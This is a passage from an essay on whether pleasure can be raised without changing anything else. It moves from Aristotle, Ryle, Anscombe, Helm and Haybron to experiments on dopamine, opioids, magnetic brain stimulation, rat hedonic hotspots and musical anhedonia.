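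Strohl thinks pleasures do share a structure. Each tends to increase the activity it is taken in, though in its own way. When he picks up a good book after his coffee, for example, he enjoys reading it, so he reads more attentively and notices more, which puts him in a better condition to enjoy it. This continues until he finds nothing more in the book or gets tired.

Strohl's reading would make even the pleasantness of Ana's pleasure depend constitutively on her playing. If the pleasantness is how well her ability and the suite fit, it cannot exist without the playing, just as a key's fit cannot exist without the key and the lock. Ben may be good at forms and enjoy one at 6, but he is then enjoying the fit between his own abilities and a form. Aristotle similarly says that nobody can have a musical person's pleasure without being musical, or a just person's pleasure without being just.

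Ben could listen to a recording of Ana, but he would get the pleasure of listening, not of playing. If he learned the cello, he could, as far as this argument goes, have the same kind of pleasure as she does. The argument ties a pleasure to a kind of activity, not to a particular person. It is separate from Aristotle's doubt that anyone would want good things if getting them meant becoming someone else. It also leaves open how narrow the kinds are. If playing music is one kind, Ana's pleasure in the suite might be the same in kind as a fiddler's in a reel.

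Wolfsdorf reads the text differently. Aristotle's verb for how pleasure comes to an activity is one he also uses for the weed that grows on mollusc shells, so it may just mean that pleasure is added on top. Wolfsdorf also argues that if pleasure improves an activity, the activity can't already have been perfect. Strohl can reply that enjoying one page improves the reading of the next. But if Wolfsdorf is right that pleasure is an addition, perhaps an attitude with which a person does something, it is less obvious that it couldn't be added to something else.

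On Strohl's reading, a number like Ana's 6 would measure how close her playing is to perfection. He thinks this explains why someone might refuse to swap a ballet ticket for any number of hot dogs, even if all she wants is a pleasant evening. The model for this is Plato's remark that a small patch of pure white is whiter than a large patch of less pure white. Duration then matters only when the activity needs time, as hearing a whole symphony does.

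This view suits people who would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Strohl thinks that abilities which can grasp more order can be perfected further, so thought ranks above sight and sight above touch. No amount of pleasure from touch would then match the pleasure of a few minutes of excellent theoretical study. Someone who has come in from the snow and got into a hot bath might agree that studying is a better way to spend time, but she would be surprised to hear that it is more pleasant.

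### Ryle and wholehearted digging

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle revived something like Aristotle's view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that someone who enjoys digging is digging with his whole heart, wanting to dig and not wanting to do anything else. Ryle wrote that "his digging was his pleasure, and not a vehicle of his pleasure," meaning that the enjoyment isn't a separate feeling that accompanies the digging.

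Ryle accepted that people have pleasant feelings. A golfer may feel glows of excitement during a round, but if asked whether he also enjoyed the stretches between them, he will say that he enjoyed the whole game. He didn't want to stop, and he didn't have to make himself concentrate. Goldstein quotes Ryle's example of a child who is absorbed in a toy railway the way ink is absorbed by blotting paper, while the child's "conscripted father" has to make himself play.

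In *Dilemmas* (1954) Ryle added several arguments that enjoyment is not a sensation. People can't say where they feel enjoyment, the way a patient can tell a doctor where it hurts. They also can't time the enjoyment of a conversation separately from the conversation, whereas they can time the pain in a toe separately from the pressure of a tight shoe, since the pain may continue after the shoe is off. Finally, people can imagine thunder without lightning, even though it never occurs, but it makes no sense to say that someone was "just enjoying" without enjoying something.

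These arguments are effective against the idea that pleasure is a separate feeling, as is Alston's later point about distraction. They are weaker against the dimension view, since nobody can time a trumpet's loudness apart from its sound either. Ryle's last argument also applies only to enjoyment. He counted joy and elation as moods, which are "pleasure" in a different sense, so he gave no reason to think Emily's cheerful Saturday needed an object.

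Philosophers gave up one part of Ryle's theory, his claim that enjoyment is a disposition. When we call a glass brittle, we are saying how it would behave if something hit it, not reporting anything going on in the glass. Ryle thought that "he is enjoying his digging" likewise describes how the digger is inclined to act and react. But the digger's enjoyment seems to be going on while he digs, and to explain why he would be annoyed if someone interrupted him. If his enjoyment is just an inclination to carry on digging, it can't be the cause of that inclination.

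Ryle's own examples also count against treating pleasure as a disposition. He observed that nobody can know something for two minutes, stop, and start again, which is how verbs for dispositions behave. Yet he allowed that someone might enjoy the first five minutes of a conversation and the last three, and detest the part in between. This isn't decisive, because some dispositions are brief, as when a road is slippery for an hour. According to Wolfsdorf, philosophers argued about this from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s and then stopped, possibly because behaviourism, the programme of explaining the mind through behaviour, was fading. Since then, everyone he surveys has treated pleasure as something that occurs.

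The idea that enjoyment is directed at something and involves a person's attention lasted longer than the account of enjoyment in terms of dispositions. In the 1960s, Terence Penelhum drew on this idea to add a difference in timing to the contrast between enjoying an activity and being pleased about a fact. On his account, enjoyment stops when its object stops, but being pleased can go on much longer. Ana's enjoyment of playing would end with the last note, though she might be pleased all evening that she had played well.

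Attention alone isn't enough for enjoyment, as Ryle himself admitted. Goldstein's terrified canoeist is absorbed in what she is doing, but she would much rather be on the bank. Ryle's account of the digger handles her case better because it includes wanting to do the activity. But then the wanting explains most of the enjoyment, and Ryle's view starts to look like Heathwood's desire theory applied to activities. It also has the same problem with compulsive scratching.

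### Bad smells, idle pleasures and joyless skill

Mill shared Aristotle's preference for higher pleasures, but objected to tying pleasure to how well a faculty is working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with smells. If perceiving better is more pleasant, then the more precise and informative of two smells should, other things being equal, be the nicer. But it may well be the worse of two bad smells, and a keener sense of smell makes a blocked drain more unpleasant. Similarly, as Ana's ear improves, she might hear for the first time that her top notes are flat, and drop from 6 to 5.

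Aristotle would answer that the object has to be good as well as the faculty, and that a drain is not a fine thing to smell. According to the encyclopedia, this account is circular if "fine" only means that people enjoy it. To avoid this, Aristotle needs another test of fineness. Strohl's suggestion about order would help with Ana, since flat notes spoil the order of a piece, but it is much harder to say what order the smell of a rose has that the smell of a drain lacks.

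Lazy pleasures suggest that good functioning isn't necessary for pleasure either. Someone half asleep in a hammock hears and thinks little, yet she may be enjoying herself more than she has all week. Lying still isn't itself an objection, because looking and listening count as activities, and Aristotle says in Book VII that pleasure is found more in rest than in movement. Strohl can add that an ability in poor condition may fit an undemanding object. He sometimes craves a cheap diner breakfast and would enjoy a better one less at those times.

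Strohl expects a pleasure to involve growing attention, but the woman in the hammock becomes less attentive as she drifts off, and the drifting is what she likes. He says his own pleasure in studying Aristotle fades when he is tired because his mind is no longer fit for it. That explanation makes it odd that sleepiness can be the best part of an afternoon in the garden.

People can also do something well without enjoying it. Ryle noted that two people may row equally well, one for the sport and the other for his health or for glory. This isn't a problem for Ryle, who thought that skill and inclination were different things, but it is for Aristotle. A professional cellist, for example, may give her three-hundredth performance of Ana's suite beautifully but without pleasure. Aristotle has a good explanation of such cases. New things delight people because their minds are intensely active about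 them, and the pleasure fades as that activity slackens. The cellist may still move her fingers as she always did, but with a less active mind.

That explanation doesn't cover an air traffic controller who works a difficult shift with complete concentration and great skill but enjoys none of it. Worry may be impeding her, but she is directing the aircraft as well as anyone could, so the worry seems to impede only her pleasure, not the activity. If her lack of pleasure is the only sign that something is impeding her, the explanation is circular in the same way as before.

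The best-known modern evidence on absorbed activity comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied what he called flow, the experience of being engaged and absorbed in what one is doing. His evidence consists mainly of people's own reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these give some support to a connection between flow and enjoyment, but perhaps also suggest that the two are different, though Csikszentmihalyi sometimes seems to want to equate them. Aristotle would predict such a connection, but we would also expect one if absorption causes a pleasant feeling, or if people simply become absorbed in what they already like. Reports of flow can't easily show which explanation is right, because all three predict that absorption and enjoyment will usually occur together.

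### How Ana's pleasure could rise

Aristotle comes close to directly answering the question about raising pleasure. He says that the same result naturally follows as long as the faculty and its object stay as they are and stand in the same relation. So if nothing about Ana, the suite or her playing changes, her pleasure will stay at 6.

She could get to 8 by practising, by playing a better instrument, or by hearing more in the music. She could also remove an impediment, such as a stiff shoulder, traffic outside or a worry about the neighbours. On Aristotle's view, this is the closest anyone can come to raising a pleasure by itself. She might play every note the same after the traffic stops, but she would listen and play more freely, and the extra pleasure would consist in that.

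Pleasure from an outside source, or alien pleasure, should usually make an activity go worse. If Ana had a box of chocolates beside her music stand and liked them enough, she would play worse. People who read better with music on seem to be a counterexample, but Strohl suggests that the music relaxes them and drowns out more distracting noises, and that they would stop reading if they enjoyed it too much. On this view, a drug could make Ana's playing more pleasant by calming her nerves, because nerves impede playing. A drug that merely added pleasure from another source should compete with the cello for her attention. If a drug raised her pleasure to 8 while she played, heard and attended exactly as before, that would be strong evidence that her pleasure had never been the perfection of her playing.

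## The argument that happiness depends on a person's projects and understanding

Even if Ana's pleasure isn't the perfection of her playing, it may still depend on what the suite means to her. After two years of work, she has more to be pleased about than a professional who plays it just as well to pass the time. Some philosophers have argued that pleasure, or at least happiness, always depends on having concerns like Ana's. If they are right, it may be impossible to make a person happier without changing anything else about her.

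### Anscombe and Moran on pleasure as a reason

Anscombe (1958) complained in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that philosophers since John Locke had treated pleasure as an internal impression, something a person simply feels. She thought this made it hard to see why pleasure should be the point of doing anything, and wrote that "no internal impression could have the consequences of pleasure." She considered this a fatal objection to Bentham and Mill. John Rawls endorsed the objection in *A Theory of Justice*, though his main argument against hedonism in that book doesn't depend on it.

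Anscombe said very little more about pleasure, but Leonard Katz, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, fills in her reasoning from her other work. If someone asks Ana why she gets up at six to practise, "I enjoy it" is a good answer because it gives a reason. But reasons make sense only against a background of what people can intelligibly want and think good. "It makes my left ear tingle" wouldn't explain much unless we also knew what she saw in the tingling. A momentary feeling can't supply that background, so pleasure can't be something we identify only by how it feels. Locke thought that people get their idea of good from feeling pleasure, but on Anscombe's view they need some idea of good before they can have the concept of pleasure.

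According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, Richard Moran thinks that someone who claims to be doing something for pleasure must be able to say what she finds pleasant and how. For Moran, the answer "for pleasure" invites another question, whereas some of Anscombe's contemporaries thought it left nothing more to ask. Ana could answer Moran's question by saying that she likes the way the opening tune comes back.

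Anscombe's argument is about what it takes to call something pleasure, which may not show what the feeling itself requires. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but a lamp could leave someone's skin in the same condition, and it would hurt just as much. Perhaps a feeling likewise counts as pleasure only in someone who has wants and values. The same feeling might still occur without them and be just as nice to have. Anscombe could object that "nice" is already a word of evaluation. It is, but the person describing the feeling might be the one evaluating it, and a baby with no idea of good might still have the feeling.

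### Helm's felt evaluations

Bennett Helm has developed a fuller theory in a similar spirit. His key term is "import", which a thing has for someone when it matters to her and so deserves her attention and action. The main example in Helm, *Emotions and Motivation*, is his anger at his children for tracking mud into the house. The anger is aimed at the children and presents them as having offended him, but it makes sense only because he cares about having a clean house. He calls this background concern the focus of the anger.

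Someone who is angry about mud in his house should also worry about cleaning it up before the dinner guests arrive, and feel relieved if he manages it and embarrassed if he doesn't. If he would feel none of these things, he doesn't really care about a clean house, and his anger is unwarranted. Helm concludes that to care about something is to have a rational, predictable pattern of emotions and desires focused on it. So nobody could have just one kind of emotion. Fear, for example, would make no sense in a creature that couldn't feel relief, hope or disappointment.

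Helm counts pleasures and pains as "felt evaluations", in which a person feels the import of something and is moved to attend and act. These feelings respond to what matters to her, but the patterns they belong to also make it matter. Helm denies that this is viciously circular because he thinks neither the feelings nor the import is prior to the other, and each makes sense only together with the other.

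If this is right, Ana's pleasure when the tune returns means that she should also be disappointed if she bungles it tomorrow, worried if her wrist starts to ache, and glad if a friend asks to hear her play. To give Ben the same pleasure in his tax form, someone would have to make tax forms matter to him in a similar way.

It is less clear what Helm's theory implies about raising Ana's pleasure. He allows for isolated lapses, so someone who once fails to feel relief may still care about his house. The pattern therefore leaves room for some variation. It may require Ana to enjoy playing well, but it doesn't obviously require her to enjoy it at 6 rather than 8.

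### Haybron on happiness as a condition

Daniel Haybron, who denied that enjoying a cracker makes anyone happier, accepts that there are simple pleasures but thinks happiness is something else. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) argues that hedonists confuse events with conditions. A pleasure is an event that lasts for a while and ends, whereas happiness is a condition, like health or a car's state of repair. A car in excellent condition may knock because of bad fuel, but a car that is prone to knocking is in worse condition even while it runs smoothly. Similarly, a depressed person can be in a good mood this afternoon and still be depressed, because she is likely to slide back.

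For Haybron, happiness consists mainly of moods and emotions, and secondarily of what a person is prone to feel. He illustrates this with a robot that guards a warehouse. When the robot finds a cockroach, it removes it and carries on as before. When it detects a break-in, it goes on high alert and treats small anomalies as threats. After several break-ins in a few weeks, it also becomes more sensitive, so it takes less to put it on high alert. Enjoying a cracker is like dealing with the cockroach. Being in a mood is like having a certain alert level, and being prone to a mood is like having a certain sensitivity.

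The guards can tell how safe the warehouse is by checking the robot's alert level. Haybron thinks that a person's emotional condition similarly sums up how things are going for her. If a friend who normally shrugs off small annoyances gets furious over one, we can guess that something is wrong without adding up her feelings over a week.

But an engineer could presumably set the robot to low alert by hand in the middle of a burglary. Haybron allows that something similar might happen to people, and that if technology let enough of them thrive emotionally while cut off from reality, happiness might no longer be a good guide to how well people are doing. So his view explains why happiness usually reflects a person's circumstances, but it doesn't imply that only better circumstances could make her happier.

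### The argument in four steps

The following argument is a reconstruction of the strongest case these philosophers' views suggest against raising happiness by itself, though none of them gives it in this form.

1. A person's happiness consists at least partly in things seeming to go well in what she cares about.
2. How things seem to be going depends on her projects, her understanding and her situation.
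3. An added pleasure either changes how things seem to her, and so changes the content of her experience, or it doesn't, and so is no part of that happiness.
4. So nobody can raise her happiness in isolation.

Suppose someone wants to make Ana happier and change nothing else. If what they add makes her playing or her friendships seem to be going better, they have changed more than how good she feels. If it doesn't, it is like a pleasant warmth in her feet, and she is no happier with her life than before. The argument rules out only changing Ana's happiness by itself. Someone could still make her happier in many ordinary ways, such as helping her with a hard passage or ending her quarrel with her sister.

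The conclusion about happiness as a whole doesn't follow if happiness consists only "at least partly" in things seeming to go well. A woman's income may consist partly of wages that depend on the hours she works, but it can rise without her working longer if she also has savings that earn interest. Similarly, if happiness has a second part, an added pleasure might belong to that part. The argument therefore needs a first premise that is much harder to defend, that happiness consists *entirely* in things seeming to go well.

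### Infants, dying patients and morphine

Katz's objections to Helm and Moran also count against the stronger version of the first premise. A baby enjoys nursing, and a kitten with a bruised leg is in pain. According to Katz, Helm's theory makes the kitten's pain depend on a background concern for the integrity of its body, and it is hard to believe that a kitten has such a concern.

Katz also imagines a terminally ill patient who has stopped caring about keeping his body intact and mainly wants a quick natural death. If pain depends on caring about one's body, his pain should fade along with that concern. It might even become pleasant on balance, since it is a sign that the death he wants is approaching. His doctors would then have no reason to give him morphine for pain. And if Moran is right that pleasure always depends on a person's skills and reasons, Katz adds, morphine couldn't comfort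 him by giving him pleasure either, so these views would be an unacceptable guide to hospice care.

Helm counts animals among the creatures that care about things. A kitten taken from its mother cries, searches for her, and settles down when it finds her. This is a small pattern of feeling and desire that needs no projects and very little understanding. Katz suggests that even if pleasure must play some role in a larger system, the role may be small, local, and shared with simpler animals. The less background pleasure needs, the less reason there is to think that Ana's pleasure depends on her two years of work.

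The patient may want to die and still want to be comfortable, or to talk to his daughter without gritting his teeth. This is surely true of most patients. But if he wants to be comfortable only because the pain is so unpleasant, his concern can't be what makes it unpleasant. Helm would again say that neither the concern nor the unpleasantness comes first. But the pattern now consists only of a pain and a wish for it to stop, which a simple feeling of pain would produce anyway.

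Katz doesn't think hedonists have won the argument. He is equally suspicious of their demand that all motivation make sense as the pursuit of pleasure and of the demand that every feeling make sense as part of a larger pattern. People sometimes enjoy a fragrance or a sunset out of proportion to anything they cared about beforehand.

### The retreat to happiness over time

Babies' pleasures and patients' pains are not obviously cases of happiness or unhappiness. Someone who accepts the first premise can therefore agree that milk, roses and morphine are pleasant without any wider background, but deny that they make a person happy in the sense parents mean when they say they just want their children to be happy. Haybron makes a similar point about potato chips and hangnails. This is probably the best reply to Katz's cases, but the argument then applies to Ana's happiness over the months and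 no longer to her pleasure during an hour at the cello.

Some philosophers reject even this. Rossi (2018) argues that sensory pleasures are similar enough to emotions to count as part of happiness. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, defends the view that happiness consists only of enjoyable experiences, each weighted by its intensity and duration. Haybron himself leaves open whether the pleasure of eating crackers differs from a mood only in degree. If it does, a steady supply of small pleasures could make someone slightly happier, whatever she thought about how her life was going.

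Good moods are a bigger problem, because nobody can dismiss them as unimportant to happiness. In *Mood and Wellbeing*, Kriegel argues that people ordinarily use "happiness" to mean a preponderance of good mood. Katz thinks the quality of a person's emotional life over time depends most on her baseline mood, the level of feeling she tends to return to when nothing special is happening, and on small departures from it.

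Suppose Emily's unexplained cheerfulness lasts all June, while her job, friends and bank balance stay the same. It would be strange to deny that she had a happy month. Heathwood (2022) faces a related problem, because he defends a theory on which happiness is a matter of satisfied desires, and people may be able to be happy without being happy about anything.

One can reply that things do seem to Emily to be going well. Her job looks more bearable and her friends more delightful, even though she can't point to anything that has improved. This is believable, and it fits Haybron's idea that a mood sums up how things are going. But a summary can change when the facts haven't, just as someone can push a fuel gauge's needle to "full" without adding fuel. So even if the first premise is true, Emily's happiness can rise while her projects and situation stay the same.

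This also limits what the second premise can show. How things seem to a person depends on her projects, understanding and situation, but also on other things, such as how well she has slept. A debt that looks manageable at breakfast can look ruinous at three in the morning, even though she knows the same facts about it.

Helm might say that her understanding has changed. He describes someone walking down an unfamiliar street at night who tells himself that he is safe but still feels afraid. The fear conflicts with his judgement, and if it persists, it may be a reason to doubt that he is safe. A feeling of ruin would similarly be a rival opinion about the debt. If this is right, any lasting change of mood is also a change in how a person understands her life. But this change in understanding would be unusual, since she could undergo it without learning or forgetting anything.

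### Enjoying the same performance more

The third premise appears to leave out a possibility. On this premise, an added pleasure must either change how things seem to Ana or be no part of her happiness.

Suppose she plays the suite on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, and as far as she can tell, it goes equally well both times. On Wednesday she makes the same two slips, hears nothing new in the music, and thinks no better of herself as a cellist. But her enjoyment is at level 6 on Tuesday and level 8 on Wednesday. She enjoys the playing itself more, so the extra enjoyment isn't like a warmth in her feet that happens to accompany the music. It would be odd to say that enjoying the playing more has nothing to do with how happy she is while she plays.

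A natural reply is that if Ana enjoys playing more, it must seem better to her, so the content of her experience has changed after all. This saves the premise but makes the conclusion trivial. If "how things seem" includes how pleasant they seem, then raising a pleasure changes how things seem by definition. Turning up a lamp likewise changes how a room looks, but the furniture can stay where it is. To show that pleasure can't be raised by itself, a defender of the argument would have to show that something besides the pleasantness must change, such as the sound of the notes or what Ana understands of them.

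Helm's theory suggests a better reply. If Ana takes more pleasure in the suite, she should also be keener to practise it, more anxious about her wrist, and more upset if she has to give it up. If none of this were true, Wednesday's extra pleasure would seem not to be pleasure in something she cares about. That may well be right, but these are differences in what she would feel at other times and in other circumstances. They could accompany the extra pleasure without changing anything about the performance, just as a hotter cup of tea takes longer to cool but is still the same kind of tea.

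Another reply is that the added pleasure would be foreign to Ana. Deonna and Teroni argue that whatever makes up a person's happiness has to engage her. This seems reasonable, and the warmth in Ana's feet might not meet the requirement. But her extra enjoyment on Wednesday could meet it, since she may be at least as engaged in her playing as she was on Tuesday. Deonna and Teroni offer the requirement as a condition that a plausible hedonism must meet, so they don't think it shows that happiness is something other than pleasure.

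A case like Ana's Wednesday may never actually occur. She might have listened a little more closely or held the bow more loosely without noticing, and her report that nothing else changed is some evidence, but not very strong. Still, the third premise requires such a case to be impossible, and the argument gives no independent reason to think it is. The practical claim that nobody can make a person happier without changing other things is easier to defend.

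### What the view predicts

Katz points out that views like Helm's may have testable consequences. They may predict that effective treatment with antidepressants brings broad changes of attitude and, less plausibly, that every passing enjoyment and every lightening of mood does too.

For example, if something lifts Emily's mood, she should also become less worried about Monday's meeting, more hopeful about a job she has applied for, slower to take offence, and more willing to say that her life is going well. If her mood lifts but she still judges that her life is a mess, Helm would say that the feeling and the judgement conflict. He would expect one of them to change eventually, at least if she is rational.

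Haybron complains that surveys of well-being usually ask only which feelings people have had and how often, while questionnaires about depression and anxiety also ask about things like difficulty relaxing. Someone who fills her week with small treats might report more good feelings than before but be just as easily upset. On Haybron's view, she would be having more pleasure without being much happier. To tell whether she is happier, researchers could ask how easily she gets upset or observe how she responds to something stressful.

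Even if attitudes do change broadly whenever mood lifts, that won't show that happiness *consists* in things seeming to go well. The same changes would occur if a good mood were a separate feeling that made people more optimistic. Cases in which one occurs without the other would be more informative. If the mood merely causes the optimism, the mood might come first, or something might block its usual effects. If someone's mood rose for several weeks while her hopes, worries and opinion of her life stayed exactly as they were, that would be strong evidence against the first premise.

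Such cases seem common among brief pleasures. A man on his way to a funeral passes a bakery and enjoys the smell of bread for ten seconds, but the day seems no better to him. Helm could say that the man cares a little about fresh bread and that the smell engages only this concern. That may be true, but then a pleasure can come and go without any broad change of attitude.

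## Experiments that change pleasure while the stimulus stays the same

A researcher can play someone the same recording twice and change her brain in between. If she enjoys it more the second time, the recording can't be the reason. Researchers have done this with music, and similar things with sugar, wine and smells. These experiments bear mostly on the practical claim, that nobody can change a pleasure without changing other things, and sometimes on the conceptual and constitutive claims. They can't test the value claim, because a rating of how pleasant something is doesn't measure how much the pleasure is worth.

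Keeping the stimulus the same doesn't guarantee that the experience stays the same. A drug might make a listener more alert, so that she notices a bass line she missed the week before and enjoys something slightly different. To show that only her pleasure changed, a researcher would also have to check what she heard and how it sounded to her. Most of the experiments below didn't include these checks.

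### Drugs and favourite songs

Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, is important in motivation and learning. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, tested whether it also affects how much people enjoy music. They gave 27 healthy people a different substance in each of three sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects; and a lactose placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was given in each session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both people's pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it again, and risperidone reduced both.

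Laura Ferreri was nevertheless cautious in PsyPost's *Listening to the music you love will make your brain release more* (2019): "We cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure." Her team wanted to find a mechanism rather than develop a drug. Results from single doses given to 27 people in a laboratory are also weak evidence about the effects of taking levodopa every day.

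The result still counts against the practical claim. The participants' projects and circumstances were presumably similar in all three sessions, and nobody gave them new information about the songs, yet their pleasure went up and down with the drug. But the songs may have sounded different to them, because dopamine affects attention, memory and anticipation. Much of the pleasure of a song seems to come from expecting what will happen next, so if levodopa sharpened those expectations, the chorus may have sounded more like something they had been waiting for.

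Much of the same team then studied opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and some that the brain makes. In *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues gave 21 people three treatments at least a week apart: oxycodone, which stimulates the opioid system; naltrexone, which blocks it; and a placebo. Each time, the participants heard ten of their own favourite excerpts and ten pop songs the researchers had chosen. They pressed one of four buttons to show how much pleasure they were feeling, from none to chills.

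The drugs did not change the ratings or the number of chills. In a statistical comparison, the data were more than a thousand times more likely if the drugs had no effect on these measures than if they had one. But at moments of high pleasure, people's skin sweated more after oxycodone than after naltrexone. The same happened when they won money in a different task.

Earlier studies of naltrexone had conflicting results. Mas-Herrero and colleagues review one in which it reduced reported pleasure and another, with 49 people, in which it did not change reported pleasure but made the pupils widen less during chills. In 2025, *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* reported brain scans in which music people enjoyed affected their opioid system, and chills were associated with opioid activity in the nucleus accumbens. So the opioid system responds when people enjoy music, but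 changing it may not change how much they enjoy it.

The evidence about dopamine isn't entirely consistent either. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, a 2026 study of 15 people, found that music affected one type of dopamine receptor, but the size of the effect didn't match how pleasant people found the music. Ferreri's drugs acted more broadly, so both results can be right. Still, treating the amount of dopamine as the amount of pleasure would be too simple.

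### Magnetic pulses

A magnetic coil held against the head can temporarily make the brain area beneath it more or less active. Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre (2017), in *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, aimed one at the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that is connected to the reward system. In one session they gave 600 pulses in short trains over about three minutes, which excites the pathway between the two. In another they gave 600 continuous pulses over 40 seconds, which inhibits it. In a third they gave a sham treatment by turning the coil at right angles to the target.

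After each treatment, participants heard the same five favourite songs and ten less familiar ones, and held down a button to show how much pleasure they felt. They could also bid on the less familiar songs with a budget of $6 a session, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. Compared with the sham treatment, the exciting pattern raised the pleasure ratings, the bids and the skin's response to the music, and the inhibiting pattern lowered all three.

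Using favourite songs helps because people already know them and are unlikely to discover much in them on another hearing. The two patterns also had opposite effects, so it is unlikely that people felt better simply because someone had stimulated their brains. But participants were rating the pleasure they were experiencing, and not all of it may have been pleasure in the song. If the pulses had put them in a good mood, the mood might have raised the rating without making them enjoy the song any more. Ana's praise from her teacher raised the same difficulty.

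In *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS*, Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 17 people and scanned their brains as they listened. Pleasure again rose and fell with the stimulation. Changes in how closely activity in the nucleus accumbens matched activity in sound-processing regions predicted how much a person's pleasure changed.

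That finding has two possible explanations. The reward system may have responded more strongly to the same information about the music. Or the hearing regions may have been working differently, in which case the music might have sounded different. How closely two regions' activity matches doesn't show which one was influencing the other.

*Changing Your Love of Music by Stimulating the Brain* (2024), an account of the second experiment for young readers, points out that the sample of 17 people was small and that their responses varied widely. Both experiments also come from the same research group. In *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste*, Massetti, Lega and colleagues (2022) stimulated the same region in 22 students with a weak electric current and found no effect on how much they liked music. This study didn't repeat the earlier work, since it used a different method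 and the excerpts lasted only seven seconds. In *Pre-frontal stimulation does not reliably increase reward responsiveness*, Hadden, Penny and colleagues (2023) followed up an influential claim about magnetic stimulation and responses to rewards other than music, and found no reliable increase. The musical effect may well be real, but it needs an independent repetition.

### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking something (the pleasure of having it) from wanting it (being drawn to get it). The two usually go together, though not in compulsive scratching. In the magnetic experiments, Mas-Herrero and colleagues treated the pleasure ratings as a measure of liking and the bids as a measure of wanting. The ratings and bids rose and fell together, so those experiments don't separate liking from wanting.

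Experiments on rats change how much the animal likes a taste while the taste stays the same. A rat can't rate its pleasure, but it licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Researchers count these expressions to measure how much a rat likes a taste. Human babies and other primates share many of them, according to *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*.

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how Susana Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of an opioid at many points in one part of the rat's nucleus accumbens, then gave the rat sugar. In an area of about one cubic millimetre, which they called a hedonic hotspot, the injection tripled the rat's liking reactions. In a similar-sized area further back it reduced them, and everywhere else it had no effect on them. But injections at any of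 these points made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual. So at most points the drug made the rats want food more without making them like it more.

This result is consistent with desire theories such as Heathwood's. On Heathwood's definition, the only desire that matters is a desire for the taste itself, for its own sake, at the moment of tasting, and a rat that eats more need not have that desire. The experiment does show that wanting in Berridge's sense isn't enough for pleasure. It is also a reason not to measure how much people enjoy a song by how much they will pay for it.

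Researchers have since found hotspots in several other parts of the rat brain. The latest, reported in 2026, is in the olfactory tubercle, a region connected with smell. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, found that a cannabis-like chemical the brain makes also increases liking reactions when it acts in the original hotspot. Blocking opioids there at the same time removed the increase, although blocking opioids alone did not change liking. The two chemicals therefore seem to work together rather than as independent sources of pleasure.

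These experiments are probably the best examples of something like the amplifier Ana would need. The sugar was the same, and a rat has no projects or opinions about sugar that the drug could have altered. This counts against the practical claim, at least for simple pleasures. It is not evidence about whether a pleasure can exist without an object, since the researchers measured reactions to a taste.

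The sugar may have tasted sweeter to the rats, and we can't ask them whether it did. A rat's face also may not show what it feels. In the opioid experiment with music, oxycodone made people's bodies react more strongly to their favourite moments, but they reported no more pleasure. If we had measured only their skin responses, we might have concluded that the drug made them enjoy the music more. Even if a rat licks its lips more when it feels more pleasure, three times as many licks doesn't necessarily mean three times as much pleasure.

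Rats and people also seem to differ in which chemical affects pleasure. In rats, opioids affect liking, while dopamine mainly affects wanting and learning. In people listening to music, dopamine changed reported pleasure and opioids didn't. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests in its summary of Ferreri's experiment that dopamine may play a different or additional role in more abstract human pleasures. If so, something that increases the pleasure of tasting sugar might not increase the pleasure of hearing music.

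### Hearing music without enjoying it

A few people hear music normally but don't enjoy it, though they enjoy other things. This is called specific musical anhedonia. In *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (2014), Mas-Herrero and three colleagues compared ten people who got very little pleasure from music with ten who got an average amount and ten who got a lot. The first group perceived music properly and recognised the emotions it expressed, but they reported little pleasure, and their skin conductance and heart rate didn't respond as other people's did. When they had a chance to win money, they responded much like everyone else.

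This is a problem for the view that pleasure is simply what happens when someone perceives a good object well. If these people hear a fine performance as accurately as anyone else, they should enjoy it. Strohl could reply that someone can pass a test of musical perception without hearing music perfectly, just as he can see his mountain clearly on days when he doesn't enjoy it. For example, someone might notice that a tune has returned without hearing the return as satisfying.

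That may be true, and it is another case in which the same stimulus doesn't guarantee the same experience. But it would be circular to say that someone isn't hearing the music perfectly just because she doesn't enjoy it. Strohl would need some other sign of what was missing from her hearing.

*The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, from 2025, found that people with musical anhedonia felt as strong a pleasurable urge to move to music as other people. They may therefore be missing only some of the pleasures of music.

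The same paper infers from musical anhedonia that people have a distinct pleasure response for each source of pleasure, which would support philosophers who think that pleasures have little in common. But this conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. People may have a single pleasure response for all sources, and in musical anhedonia only the connection between music perception and that response may be impaired.

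Brain studies offer some support for the idea that, in people with musical anhedonia, information about music may not reach a reward system that works normally for food and money. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes BW, a person with a severe form of the condition. The nerve fibres connecting BW's hearing regions to the nucleus accumbens on the left side were unusual and had a lower volume. *Music Therapy for Reduction of Anhedonia*, from 2026, reports that people with musical anhedonia show less activity in the nucleus accumbens when they listen to music, and a weaker connection between it and a hearing region on the right side.

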